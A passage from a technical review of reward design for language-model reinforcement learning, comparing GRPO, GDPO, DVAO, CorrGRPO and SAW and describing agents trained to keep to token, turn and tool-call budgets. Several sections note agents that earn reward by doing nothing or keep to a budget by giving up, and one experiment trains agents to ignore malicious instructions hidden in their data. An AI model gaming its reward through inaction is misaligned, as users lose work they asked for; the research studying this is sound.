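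When the auxiliary terms had a weight of 0.75, the robot arm almost never succeeded, with or without the curriculum. At that weight, they count three times as much as the task, so doing nothing may be the better policy, and no order of training can change that. Freitag and colleagues also cite work on autonomous trucks by Pathare and colleagues, who used a curriculum that added reward terms in three stages and found it largely ineffective.

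### How GRPO can cancel the price

Language models face the same problem when designers reward them for correct answers and for short ones. Many designers train them with GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each question and gives answer j the advantage

Aⱼ = (rⱼ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Answers with negative advantages become less likely. With several rewards, researchers usually add them up and then apply this formula to the totals.

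Dividing by the standard deviation can cancel the penalty weight λ. Suppose an agent fails a hard question in three full attempts and does nothing on a fourth. The rewards are −6λ, −6λ, −6λ and 0. The advantages are −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 1.5 whether λ is 1 or 0.01, because λ multiplies both the numerator and the denominator. Lowering λ therefore doesn't protect a beginner on the questions it always fails.

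If one of the three attempts succeeds, the price matters again. Doing nothing then has an advantage of 0.41 at a price of 1 and −0.42 at a price of 0.1.

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) studies language-model agents that receive a small extra reward for predictions. It describes the same cancellation in groups where every attempt fails. The extra reward can be a tiny part of the return and still dominate the advantage.

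### Normalising each reward separately

In the Nvidia paper *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) object to a different effect of the formula. When two answers to a question are each scored by the sum of two rewards, each 0 or 1, GRPO gives the same advantages whether the better answer beats the other on one reward or on both.

| Totals of the two answers | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
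| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |

Liu and colleagues call this a collapse of the reward signal and argue that an answer which earns both rewards deserves a stronger push. Their method, GDPO, applies the formula to each reward separately and then adds the results:

Aⱼ = Σₖ wₖ · (rₖⱼ − mean of rₖ) / (standard deviation of rₖ).

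Here rₖⱼ is reward k for answer j, and wₖ is that reward's weight. A last step, not shown in the table, rescales the advantages across the whole batch of questions so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

Leaving out GRPO's division would also separate the first two rows of the table, giving advantages of ±0.5 and ±1. Liu and colleagues tried this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model learning to call tools in a required format. The model never learned the format and scored 0% on it, compared with 76.3% when trained with GRPO and 80.7% with GDPO. Training with GDPO also led the model to choose the right calls slightly more often than training with GRPO (32.8% compared with 30.2%).

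Separate normalisation has the side effect that it can change the ranking within a group. In the running example, suppose a group contains one each of A, B and C, and the price is 1. GRPO gives them advantages of −0.80, −0.32 and 1.12, which strongly favour C. With equal weights, GDPO gives 0.07, −0.13 and 0.06 before the batch step, so A is slightly ahead of C.

This happens because GDPO divides task value by its standard deviation of 5.03 and cost by its standard deviation of 3. Within this group, each unit of cost then counts as much as 5.03/3 ≈ 1.68 units of value, just above the ratio of 5/3 at which A overtakes C. Rescaling objectives under a weighted sum produces the same near-tie, but GDPO recalculates the scale for every question, so a weight in GDPO doesn't set a fixed trade-off between value and resources.

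### Length against accuracy

The main test of resource use in *GDPO* rewarded models for both accuracy and brevity on competition mathematics problems. The models earned 1 point for a correct answer and 1 point for using at most 4,000 tokens. The researchers trained three models for 500 steps, with 16 answers per question.

On the smallest model, both GRPO and GDPO reached an almost perfect length score within about 100 steps. Accuracy on the training problems fell during those steps because the model shortened its answers before it had learned to solve the problems concisely. Accuracy then recovered more under GDPO than under GRPO, where it began to decline again after about 400 steps.

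Lowering the weight on length did not reliably solve the problem. For a model with 7 billion parameters, cutting the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-length answers by at most 1.3 percentage points on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly loosened the limit. For GRPO, part of the reason is probably that the weight cancels out when all the answers to a question are wrong or all are right, because length alone then determines the advantages.

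Liu and colleagues had more success by making the easy reward conditional on the hard one. An answer earned the length reward only if it was short and correct. The table shows the results for the larger model on AIME.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Answers over 4,000 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 85.6 |
| GRPO, all short answers rewarded | 50.2 | 2.1 |
| GDPO, all short answers rewarded | 53.1 | 0.2 |
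| GRPO, only short correct answers rewarded | 53.3 | 29.2 |
| GDPO, only short correct answers rewarded | 57.7 | 12.3 |

Under the conditional reward, accuracy on the training problems dipped only slightly at the start, and lowering the weight on length now steadily increased the number of long answers. GDPO with this reward was the only version more accurate than the original model.

The share of over-length answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%, as one would expect when a wrong answer earns no reward whatever its length. Training then does not directly discourage long attempts that are likely to fail. On an easier benchmark, where over 90% of answers were correct, only 1.4% were too long.

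*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training language models, also recommends making auxiliary rewards depend on correctness. It bases this on four attempts with GDPO-style methods, none of which beat a baseline that used a single reward with such conditions built in. One run became unstable and another ran out of memory, so those two are weak evidence against GDPO itself.

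The condition can also be reversed. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe images and rewarded good language only if the caption's length was close enough to that of a reference caption. They wanted to prevent captions that were too long or too short, and argued that a penalty that grew steadily with the difference in length would limit exploration early in training.

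### A test in which GDPO failed

*DVAO* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Alibaba Cloud, reports a similar experiment with a very different result. The experiment also gave equal weight to rewards for correct answers and for answers of at most 4,000 tokens. The table shows averages over five mathematics benchmarks for Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Answers within the limit (%) |
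|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 90.4 |
| GRPO on accuracy alone | 39.9 | 77.8 |
| GRPO on summed rewards | 39.0 | 96.4 |
| Separate normalisation, no batch step | 38.8 | 96.2 |
| GDPO | 13.4 | 97.8 |
| DVAO | 42.2 | 99.9 |

Training with GDPO roughly halved the model's accuracy. A model twice the size showed the same pattern. Its accuracy was 33.3% before training, 14.7% after training with GDPO, and 46.3% after training with summed rewards.

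Liu and colleagues started with models that already reasoned at length and had to learn to be brief. Jiang and colleagues started with base models, which have had no training to follow instructions. The base models' answers averaged about 800 tokens at first and nearly all met the limit, so these models had to learn to write more.

In that situation, separate normalisation can penalise the answers that training should reinforce. Suppose 15 of 16 answers are short, half of the 16 are correct, and the one long answer is among the correct ones. Summing the rewards gives the long correct answer the same advantage as a short wrong one, −0.85. Before the batch step, GDPO gives the long correct answer −2.78 and a short wrong one −0.72. Almost every answer meets the limit, so the standard deviation of the length reward is small, and dividing by it magnifies the penalty for the rare violation.

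This can't be the whole explanation, because separate normalisation without the batch step has the same preference and still reached 38.8%. The comparison points to the batch step, or to how the researchers implemented it. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) shows the effect of this step in the simplest case, a single reward. If only M of the B questions in a batch have answers with different scores, the step multiplies their advantages by √(B/M), which doubles them when M is a quarter of B.

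Liu and colleagues used batches of 512 questions instead of 128. They also used dynamic sampling, which in its usual form skips questions the model always gets right or always gets wrong. That would keep M close to B. But they found that training sometimes failed without the batch step, so the two papers' results conflict on whether the step helps. Neither paper establishes why GDPO failed on the base models.

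GDPO did, however, beat summed rewards when Jiang and colleagues trained two other models to call tools. Its accuracy was 52.7% and 60.1%, compared with 51.0% and 58.4% for summed rewards. DVAO again did best, with 56.7% and 63.0%.

### What DVAO changes

Jiang and colleagues present DVAO as a method that shifts weight towards the rewards that vary most within a group. Let μₖ be the mean of reward k in the group and σₖ its standard deviation. DVAO normalises each reward separately, as GDPO does, but replaces the weight wₖ with

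wₖσₖ / Σₗ wₗσₗ.

The σₖ in the new weight cancels the σₖ in the normalised reward, which leaves

Aⱼ = Σₖ wₖ(rₖⱼ − μₖ) / Σₖ wₖσₖ.

DVAO and GRPO have the same numerator, the weighted sum of the rewards minus its group average. GRPO divides it by the standard deviation of the weighted sum, while DVAO divides it by the weighted sum of the rewards' standard deviations, which is never smaller. DVAO therefore keeps the relative weights the designer chose and every answer's rank within its group, and changes only how strongly each question affects the model.

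The two denominators are equal when the rewards are perfectly correlated. When the rewards conflict, DVAO makes smaller updates than GRPO. For A, B and C at a price of 1, DVAO gives advantages of −0.21, −0.08 and 0.29, which are about a quarter of GRPO's, and C's is still by far the highest.

DVAO also does not fix the collapse that motivated GDPO. With two answers and two equally weighted rewards, totals of (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 2) all still produce advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. DVAO nevertheless had the highest average accuracy of the multi-reward methods in every comparison by Jiang and colleagues, so the collapse was evidently not the main obstacle there.

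### Should equal totals give equal advantages?

Ye and colleagues object that summing rewards loses information. If the other answers in the group stay the same, GRPO gives an answer the same advantage for every combination of rewards with the same total. An accurate but incomplete caption therefore gets the same advantage as a complete but less accurate one when their totals match. Ye and colleagues report better captions with GDPO.

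Whether the information matters depends on what the weights mean. If the designer values a correct long answer and a wrong short one equally, the two should have equal advantages, and a method that separates them optimizes for something else. If the designer prefers the correct answer, the fix is to give correctness a larger weight or put a condition on the length reward. GDPO separates the two answers according to how much each reward varies in the group, which may not reflect the designer's preference.

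Suppose a group has four answers, where one is correct but long, two are short but wrong, and one is long and wrong. GDPO gives the correct answer an advantage of 0.63 and each short answer 0.37, because correctness is rarer than brevity in this group. This helps the harder goal, whereas in the earlier group of 16, GDPO helped the easier goal because long answers were rare.

GDPO doesn't always distinguish answers with equal total rewards either. If three answers have first rewards of (1, 1, 0) and second rewards of (0, 0, 1), the separately normalised rewards are non-zero, but with equal weights they cancel exactly when added. Liu and colleagues give this example but say that GDPO gives the answers non-zero advantages. The same cancellation happens with any two equally weighted rewards if every answer in the group has the same total.

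It is reasonable for GDPO's training signal to differ from the final goal at some steps, since a model may learn faster if it first works on its most frequent errors. The designer then has to check that the finished model makes the intended trade-off. GRPO's equal treatment of totals of (0, 1) and (0, 2) is a separate issue, which concerns how much two different questions should influence the model. It also arises with a single reward, where GRPO treats (0, 1) and (0, 100) alike.

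### Rescaling by correlation

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, also keep GRPO's numerator and change the denominator. They divide by the square root of the sum of all the correlations between rewards, including each reward's correlation of 1 with itself, so a reward measured on a large scale no longer dominates the denominator. They point out that, as with DVAO, each question pushes the model in the same direction as under GRPO, and only the questions' relative influence changes.

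However, DVAO and CorrGRPO treat conflict in opposite ways. When rewards conflict, their correlations are negative, so CorrGRPO's denominator shrinks and its updates grow. In the group of A, B and C, value and thrift have a correlation of −0.993, and C's advantage is about 20, compared with 1.12 under GRPO. This conflict is extreme, but a reward for reaching a goal and a reward for saving resources are more likely to conflict than most pairs of rewards.

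In the main experiment, models wrote programs and could earn seven rewards, including one for programs that ran faster than a reference program. Hu and colleagues also made efficiency conditional on success, giving this reward only to programs that passed every test. With their method, the largest model (7 billion parameters) solved an average of 51.5% of problems across four benchmarks, compared with 47.3% with GRPO and 48.9% with GDPO. On the benchmark that measured speed, 51.4% of its correct programs beat the reference, up from 44.7% with GRPO. But fewer of its programs ran without errors, 80.7% compared with 85.5%.

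CorrGRPO also raised average scores for tool calls by about two to three percentage points over GRPO on three models. In another experiment, agents earned one reward for completing a user's task and another for ignoring malicious instructions hidden in the data they read. An agent can earn the second reward by doing nothing, as it can with a reward for thrift. On a benchmark not used in training, one model's success rate on tasks without an attack fell from 64.8% to 30.0% after training with GRPO, but only to 59.8% with CorrGRPO.

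### Giving weight to what is still unlearned

*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tries to correct for the different speeds at which a model learns its goals. Once the model has nearly mastered a goal, the remaining differences in that goal's reward are mostly noise. GDPO scales this noise up until it counts as much as the differences in a reward the model is still learning. In the paper's example, random variations of 0.05 in a mastered reward become advantages of about 1.4, enough to reverse the order of the two best answers.

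SAW weights each reward by its coefficient of variation, which is its standard deviation divided by its mean over the whole batch. For rewards of 0 or 1, the coefficient is large when success is rare. If 10% of answers are correct and 95% are short, the coefficients are 3 for correctness and 0.23 for length, so correctness gets 93% of the weight. The weights become more equal as the model improves.

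SAW's gains were small. On a benchmark of tool calls, it raised the accuracy of a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 32.6% to 33.5% when used with GRPO, and from 33.8% to 34.0% with GDPO. Summaries written by the same model improved from 18.2 to 18.8 points out of 20 with GRPO. But SAW added less than 3% to training time, while a method that compares the gradients of the different rewards more than doubled it.

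These experiments also show that the easier goal can be one a designer wouldn't expect. When the models learned to call tools, they stopped improving at choosing the right calls after about 30 steps, before they had learned much of the required format. The difference in scale may have contributed, since the reward for correct calls ranged from −3 to 3 and the reward for format only from 0 to 1.

SAW can't help a model that never answers correctly. If no answer in a batch is correct, the correctness reward doesn't vary, so SAW gives it zero weight and puts all the weight on brevity. Rewarding brevity only in correct answers prevents this, because every answer in the batch then scores zero on both rewards and the model doesn't change. The model still needs some questions it can answer before it can learn anything.

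## Training language-model agents to keep to a stated budget

In the running example, an agent should take course B if the user allows it 3 units of resource for a task, and course C if the user allows 6. Several research groups now state the budget in the agent's instructions and train one policy to adapt to it, instead of training a separate agent for each budget.

### Tokens, tool calls and turns

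A language-model agent's most important resources are tokens, tool calls and turns. A turn is one round in which the model writes something and its environment replies. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes the number of output tokens as a key factor in the cost of serving a model. Frequent tool calls add to this cost because they give the model a lot of new text to process. Turns mainly add time, because the model has to wait for each reply.

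Saving one of these resources does not always save the others. An agent that puts five tool calls into one block of code uses one turn instead of five, but it still makes five calls. If it writes a long plan first so that it needs fewer calls, it uses more tokens. The designer has to choose which resource to limit, or convert them all into one unit. *RSIGym* (2026), an environment for agents that do AI research, takes the second approach. Data generation, model training and evaluation all draw on a single budget, and the agent can check its balance at any time. When the budget runs out, the environment blocks any further work that would draw on it and stops any training run in progress.

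Extra resources often help a lot at first and then very little. *DeskCraft* (2026), a benchmark of professional work on a desktop computer, gave the model Kimi K2.6 up to 300 steps per task. The model completed 17.0% of tasks within 25 steps and 34.3% within 100. It completed only 13 more tasks after step 100, and none after step 200. However, because the agent had 300 steps available, these figures may understate what it could do with fewer. An agent told at the start that it had only 25 steps could plan for that, and might complete more than 17.0% of tasks.

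### One long answer compared with many turns

Most earlier work on budgets for language models concerned the length of a single answer. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) discuss two examples from 2025 in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*. L1, by Aggarwal and Welleck, trains a reasoning model to keep to a token budget. Lamb and colleagues cite DLER, by Shih-Yang Liu and colleagues, for the simpler rule of stopping the model at the limit and rewarding only what it has achieved by then. LACONIC also deals with single answers and caps their average length.

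A budget shared over many turns is harder to manage than a budget for a single answer, because the replies an agent gets along the way can change its plan. Suppose an agent has 10 turns to find a friend's message, work out what the user owes and send a payment. If it spends four turns reading about the payment app, it has six left for everything else. After each reply, it must decide whether to look something up, act on what it knows or check its work, and it can't be sure how many more turns the task will need.

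According to Lamb and colleagues, *Budget-Aware Tool-Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Tengxiao Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that raising a search agent's limit on tool calls did not by itself improve its results. Showing the agent its total and remaining budget could help large models use a higher limit, but only when combined with strategies for planning and verification. Designers usually build such strategies into the software that runs the agent. Lamb and colleagues ask whether the model itself can learn to spread its budget over the turns.

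### How the experiment worked

Lamb and colleagues trained two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters. Most of the experiments used AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes Python code to carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps. The others used BabyAI, in which an agent moves through a grid and handles objects but sees only the area in front of it.

The training gave each attempt a budget in one of three units:

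- turns, where one block of code or one list of moves counts as one turn, however much it contains;
- tool calls, where every call to an app counts, including calls that only look up instructions;
- tokens, where everything the model writes counts, including its reasoning.

In BabyAI, the budgets limited only turns. Each policy learned to manage one resource in one environment, but under six different budgets. For the larger model on AppWorld, the turn budgets ranged from 10 to 29. The researchers based these on how many turns the model used after training on task success alone, so some were tight and others generous.

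The agent reads its total budget at the start and the remaining amount after every turn. This is the augmented state described earlier, written in words. If the agent exceeds its budget, the message shows by how much. The instructions also include advice for each resource, such as combining tool calls in one block to use fewer turns.

The researchers trained with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, and compared eight attempts at the same task under the same budget. Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, so it avoids the cancellation of small penalties described earlier. It also does not average the update over the tokens in each answer. That averaging penalizes a long failed attempt less per token than a short one, which can lead a model to make its failed attempts longer.

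The study uses two main measures. Budget utility is the probability that the agent completes the task within the budget. Natural compliance is the probability that the agent, with nothing forcing it to stop, finishes within the budget, whether or not it succeeds at the task. Neither measure is enough alone. For example, an agent that gives up immediately has perfect natural compliance but no budget utility.

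### What should an overspending success earn?

The researchers compared ten rewards that depend on the budget. Let x be the resources used divided by the budget, so x = 1.2 means overspending by 20%. R is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 if it doesn't. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and Λ is a learned penalty for overspending.

| Reward | Formula | Success at the limit | Success, 20% over | Failure, 20% over |
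|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | R, but the attempt stops at the limit | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero for overspending | R if x ≤ 1, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 for overspending | R if x ≤ 1, otherwise −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Linear cost | R − min(1, x/2) | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Sigmoid cost | R − σ(2(x − 1)) | 0.5 | 0.40 | −0.60 |
| Sigmoid overrun | R + 1 − 2σ(2·max(x − 1, 0)) | 1 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| Linear overrun | R − 0.5·min(max(x − 1, 0), 1) | 1 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
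| Exponential overrun | R·exp(−2·max(x − 1, 0)) | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Learned price | R − Λ if x > 1, otherwise R | 1 | 1 − Λ | −Λ |
| Combined | linear overrun, minus Λ if x > 1 | 1 | 0.9 − Λ | −0.1 − Λ |

Under the cut-off rule, an attempt that would have succeeded at 1.2 times the budget is stopped before it succeeds, so it receives a reward of 0. The zero rule is the simple budget utility function described earlier, with a task value of 1. It gives the same reward to every attempt that exceeds the budget, whether or not the attempt succeeds, while most of the other rewards give some credit for completing the task over budget.

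The linear and sigmoid costs lower the reward even before the agent reaches the limit. Under the linear cost, each unit of resource used lowers the reward by 1/(2b), where b is the budget. Each turn therefore lowers it by 0.05 when the budget is 10 turns and by 0.025 when the budget is 20. An attempt that uses the whole budget receives 0.5 if it succeeds and −0.5 if it fails, so it is worth making only if it succeeds more than half the time. This could recreate the inaction trap for an agent that is just starting to learn. The models in the study already had general post-training, which may have reduced that danger.

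The learned penalty works like the penalties for average caps, but it is adjusted according to how often the agent overspends. Each of the six budgets has its own penalty, which rises when more than 5% of attempts at that budget overspend and falls when fewer do. With a single penalty for all budgets, the agent could overspend often on tight budgets and offset this by overspending less often on generous ones. The penalty cannot exceed 1, or 0.5 in the combined reward, so that a success that overspends never gets a lower reward than a failure within the budget.

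The penalty weight for each budget rises much faster than it falls. For the larger model, the weight increases by 0.057 if every attempt in the batch at that budget overspends, and decreases by 0.003 if none does. It can climb from zero to its ceiling of 1 within 18 updates but would need more than 300 to fall back to zero, and training lasted only 120 updates. A weight that climbs early can stay high even after the agent has learned to keep to the budget.

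### Which rewards worked best

Before training, the models used their budgets poorly, even though they received the same budget messages as the trained ones. With a budget of 36 turns on AppWorld, the larger model completed 37% of tasks within the budget and the smaller one 19%. When the budget was set in tokens, the larger model exceeded it in more than half of its attempts. Training on task success alone improved both success and compliance with the budget, but compliance remained weak. The better budget-dependent rewards improved both further.

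To compare the ten rewards, the researchers calculated how far each one's budget utility fell below the highest at each budget. The table shows these gaps averaged over two models and four combinations of environment and resource. Its last column gives the share of budgets at which each reward did best, including ties.

| Reward | Average gap to the best (points) | Best at a budget (%) |
|---|---|---|
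| Combined | 2.92 | 10.8 |
| Zero for overspending | 3.33 | 12.4 |
| Linear cost | 3.75 | 11.6 |
| Sigmoid overrun | 3.82 | 20.1 |
| Sigmoid cost | 4.31 | 14.0 |
| Exponential overrun | 4.32 | 7.8 |
| −1 for overspending | 6.00 | 16.1 |
| Learned price | 7.46 | 3.1 |
| Cut-off | 7.56 | 6.6 |
| Linear overrun | 14.01 | 3.1 |

The linear overrun penalty did worst, perhaps because it can be too small to discourage overspending. Suppose an agent can complete a task 60% of the time within its budget, or 90% of the time if it always uses 50% more than its budget. The linear penalty for that overrun is 0.25, so overspending earns an average reward of 0.9 − 0.25 = 0.65, more than the 0.6 for complying. The sigmoid penalty for the same overrun is 0.46, which lowers the reward for overspending to 0.44, so complying is better. Adding a learned price to the linear penalty has a similar effect, and this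 combination had the smallest average gap of all.

Agents trained under the −1 rule generally kept to the budget most often, but they completed fewer tasks. For example, an agent close to its limit might have a 40% chance of finishing in time and otherwise overspend. If it stops now, it fails within the budget and gets a reward of 0. Under the zero rule, continuing has an expected reward of 0.4, so the agent should try. Under the −1 rule, the expected reward is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so it should stop. Lamb and colleagues likewise suggest that the −1 rule may make agents hesitant near the limit. That caution is useful when an overrun does real damage, but it wastes chances to finish when the system will cut the agent off anyway.

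Keeping overruns small did not require heavier penalties for larger ones. Agents trained with the zero rule or the −1 rule usually exceeded the budget by comparatively little when they overspent, even though both rules give the same reward for an overrun of 1% as for one of 100%.

### Why overspending attempts should finish

The cut-off rule and the zero rule both give no reward for a success that comes too late, but the zero rule's average gap was less than half that of the cut-off rule. If two of eight attempts succeed within the budget and the other six run over, both rules give the successful attempts an advantage of 0.75 and the others −0.25. Under the zero rule, the negative advantage also applies to what the agent wrote after the limit, so training discourages those actions. The cut-off rule stops the agent at the limit, so the agent learns nothing about what to do beyond it. Its perfect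 compliance during training is therefore no evidence that it would stop without being forced to.

A model can learn more from overspending attempts when the reward gives partial credit. Suppose all eight attempts exceed a tight budget by 20%, but three of them complete the task. The zero rule gives every attempt 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model doesn't change. With the sigmoid overrun penalty, the successes get 0.80 and the failures −0.20, for advantages of 0.625 and −0.375. The model learns to complete the task and can later learn to use fewer resources. This matters most early in training, when successes within a tight budget are rare.

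If all eight attempts fail and overspend, the learned penalty alone gives them equal rewards, however large it is. The combined reward still separates an attempt that is 10% over budget from one that is 80% over, because the linear penalty deducts 0.05 from the first and 0.4 from the second. Lamb and colleagues therefore included both, using the learned penalty to control how often the agent overspends and the linear penalty to push it toward smaller overruns when every attempt is over the limit.

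Letting attempts continue takes more computation during training, since the model has to generate the extra steps. The cut-off rule allows more attempts in the same time, so a designer with little computation to spare might accept its lower budget utility.

### What the agents learned to do

Agents trained with turn budgets learned to combine tool calls in a single turn. The policies trained with the zero rule, the sigmoid overrun penalty and the combined reward made about 1.9 calls per turn when they had 10 turns, and about 1.5 to 1.6 when they had 32. The untrained model made 1.45 calls per turn with a budget of 15, and training on task success alone reduced this to 1.03, because that reward gave no benefit for saving turns. All the models received the same advice to combine calls, so the advice alone doesn't explain the difference.

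In one BabyAI task with a budget of seven turns, the agent estimated that it would need at most five. It sent the seven moves to the second door in a single turn and finished the task in four turns. Batching moves is also risky because the agent sees nothing between them, and a single move that the environment doesn't recognise cancels the whole batch and still uses up the turn.

Agents generally used more tokens and turns when they had larger budgets or harder tasks. Tool calls rose sharply with difficulty but changed little with the budget. When each call counts separately, combining calls in one block doesn't reduce the total, so the agent can use fewer only by leaving some out, and many of them may be necessary.

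The behaviour carried over to budgets the agents had not seen in training. On AppWorld, these included turn and tool-call budgets both smaller and larger than any in training, although the new token budgets all lay within the training range. The better policies also kept their advantage on 417 harder AppWorld tasks, some involving unfamiliar apps, and, without retraining, on ASTRA, a benchmark of personal-assistant tasks involving email, calendars, messages and contacts. The researchers gave ASTRA the same Python interface as AppWorld, so it tested the agents on new tasks and tools but not on a new interface.

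### How reliable the ranking is

Most of the comparisons rest on one training run for each reward in each setting. Lamb and colleagues repeated training for the linear and sigmoid overrun penalties with two more random seeds, using the larger model on AppWorld with turn budgets. At medium budgets, results varied between seeds by about 10 points for the linear penalty and a few points for the sigmoid penalty. The sigmoid penalty still generally did better at tight and medium budgets.

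There is therefore fairly good evidence that the linear overrun penalty is a poor choice, but not enough to rank the best-scoring rewards. The combined reward beat the zero rule by only 0.41 points on average, much less than the variation between seeds. The zero rule also needs no learned weight on resource use and no penalty size to set, so it is a sensible first choice for a designer who wants a simple reward.

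Each policy in the study managed only one resource, so the experiments don't show whether an agent can keep to limits on tokens, tool calls and turns together. An agent that only has to save turns may write longer blocks of code and use more tokens. The budget stayed fixed throughout each attempt, whereas a user might change it partway through. The researchers didn't test the budget messages and the written advice separately, so it's unclear how much each contributed to the improvement.

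No method complied perfectly in every setting. Because the learned prices are capped, they can't guarantee meeting the target of overspending in at most 5% of attempts. Enforcing a strict limit still requires stopping the agent when it reaches that limit, though training may make this necessary less often.

### Saving resources within the budget

The zero rule gives an agent no reason to use less than its full budget. With a budget of 10 calls, a successful attempt earns 1 whether it uses 3 calls or all 10. This suits a user who has already paid for the full budget, but a user who pays for each call would also want the agent to avoid unnecessary calls.

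*One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) trains a search agent with an extra reward for such savings. For a correct answer, this extra reward is the fraction of the budget that remains, multiplied by a factor that compares the attempt with the most efficient correct attempt in the same group. Without that factor, the attempt with 3 calls would get 0.7 and the one with 10 calls would get 0. A wrong answer gets no extra reward, as with the conditional length rewards described earlier.

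*CARE-PO* (2026) divides the number of tool calls each agent makes by an estimate of how many the task requires. If a task needs about three calls, one more call adds 1/3 to this ratio, while on a task that needs ten it adds only 1/10. A fixed penalty per call would discourage extra calls equally on both tasks and might deter the agent from attempting the longer one. The method also multiplies task success by efficiency instead of subtracting a penalty, so a failed attempt never ranks above a successful one.

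A subtracted penalty can give the same guarantee if it is capped at a suitable value. Under the linear cost in the table, the largest deduction is 1, so a success never scores below 0 and a failure never scores above 0. The −1 rule lacks this guarantee by design, because it ranks a failure within the budget above a success that exceeds it.

### Effort levels in commercial models

Developers of commercial models often offer effort levels instead of numerical budgets. According to Raschka's *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models came with roughly five or six levels each. Moonshot AI's *use thinking effort* lists three levels for Kimi K3 (low, high and max), with max as the default. An effort level sets how much weight the model gives to saving resources, but it doesn't guarantee that a task will stay below a particular number of tokens.

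*Kimi K3* (2026) describes reinforcement learning at several effort levels on general, agentic and coding tasks. Lamb and colleagues explain that Moonshot AI used a step-function reward to train a separate expert for each effort level in agentic tasks. They cite Kimi K3 as the source of the −1 rule, which penalizes a small overrun as much as a large one. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, by genaiassembling, describes nine experts, one for each combination of three effort levels and three kinds of task. Moonshot AI then distilled the experts into one model by training it to imitate them.

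This resembles the outer-loop methods described earlier, and every new effort level requires more training. Lamb and colleagues' policies take the budget as a number in the text, so they can handle budgets between those used in training. But their models were much smaller and were trained on a narrower range of tasks, so the results don't show that a single training run would work as well at Kimi K3's scale.

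DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses one model for all effort levels. The instructions contain a number from 1 to 100, and higher numbers request more thorough reasoning. During training, the model earns its usual reward plus a length term:

length reward = −min(C_max, k(m)·ℓ/L), with k(m) = k₀·exp(−(m − m_min)/τ).

Here ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens, L is a reference length, m is the effort level and C_max is the largest possible deduction. The penalty grows linearly with length until it reaches C_max. The coefficient k(m) falls as the effort level rises, at a rate set by τ. If τ were 25, for example, the coefficient at level 100 would be about 14% of its value at level 50. As in Lamb and colleagues' experiments, training compares each attempt only with others on the same question at the same effort level, so a long answer at high effort isn't disadvantaged by comparison with a short one at low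 effort.

Each effort level therefore sets a price, whereas the linear cost in Lamb and colleagues' comparison derives its price from a stated budget. Raising the level from 25 to 100 had these effects, with about 2.5 times as many output tokens:

| Test | Success at level 25 (%) | Success at level 100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of eight reasoning benchmarks | 67.1 | 76.3 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (software engineering) | 66.0 | 74.2 |
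| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (work in a command line) | 82.4 | 90.6 |

Levels between 60 and 80 gave most of the accuracy of level 100 with less than half the tokens. The final step to level 100 made agents' attempts 1.6 to 1.8 times as long and improved results only slightly. When returns diminish like this, a penalty on tokens can select points in the middle of the front, which it could not do in the example with A, B and C. But DeepSeek's figures are averages over many tasks, and an individual task may still have a jump like the one from A to C.

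DeepSeek's API offers levels 50, 75 and 100 under the names low, high and max, so even its lowest setting is in the middle of the scale. The model also responds to levels that were not in its training, much as Lamb and colleagues' agents respond to new budgets.

For teams of agents, DeepSeek also penalises delay, measured as the time taken by the longest chain of steps that must run one after another. If three agents work in parallel on independent parts that take 2, 3 and 4 minutes, the delay is 4 minutes, not 9. This encourages agents to divide up the work, but it doesn't limit the total number of tokens they use, so a team could finish sooner than a single agent and still use more tokens.

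### Separating thrift from skill

An agent's reward can rise during training partly because it incurs fewer penalties, not only because it completes more tasks. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, describes an agent trained for knowledge work whose reward after penalties rose from 58.9% to 80.2%. Its task score before penalties rose less, from 69.3% to 80.3%. About half of the 21.3-point gain in reward therefore came from avoiding penalties, such as those for repeated tool calls.

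Avoiding penalties can benefit the user, who may care about wasted calls. But a designer who looks only at the combined reward can't tell whether the agent has become more capable, uses fewer resources, or does both. Plotting task success and resource use separately for each budget would show the difference and reveal an agent that keeps to its budget by giving up.
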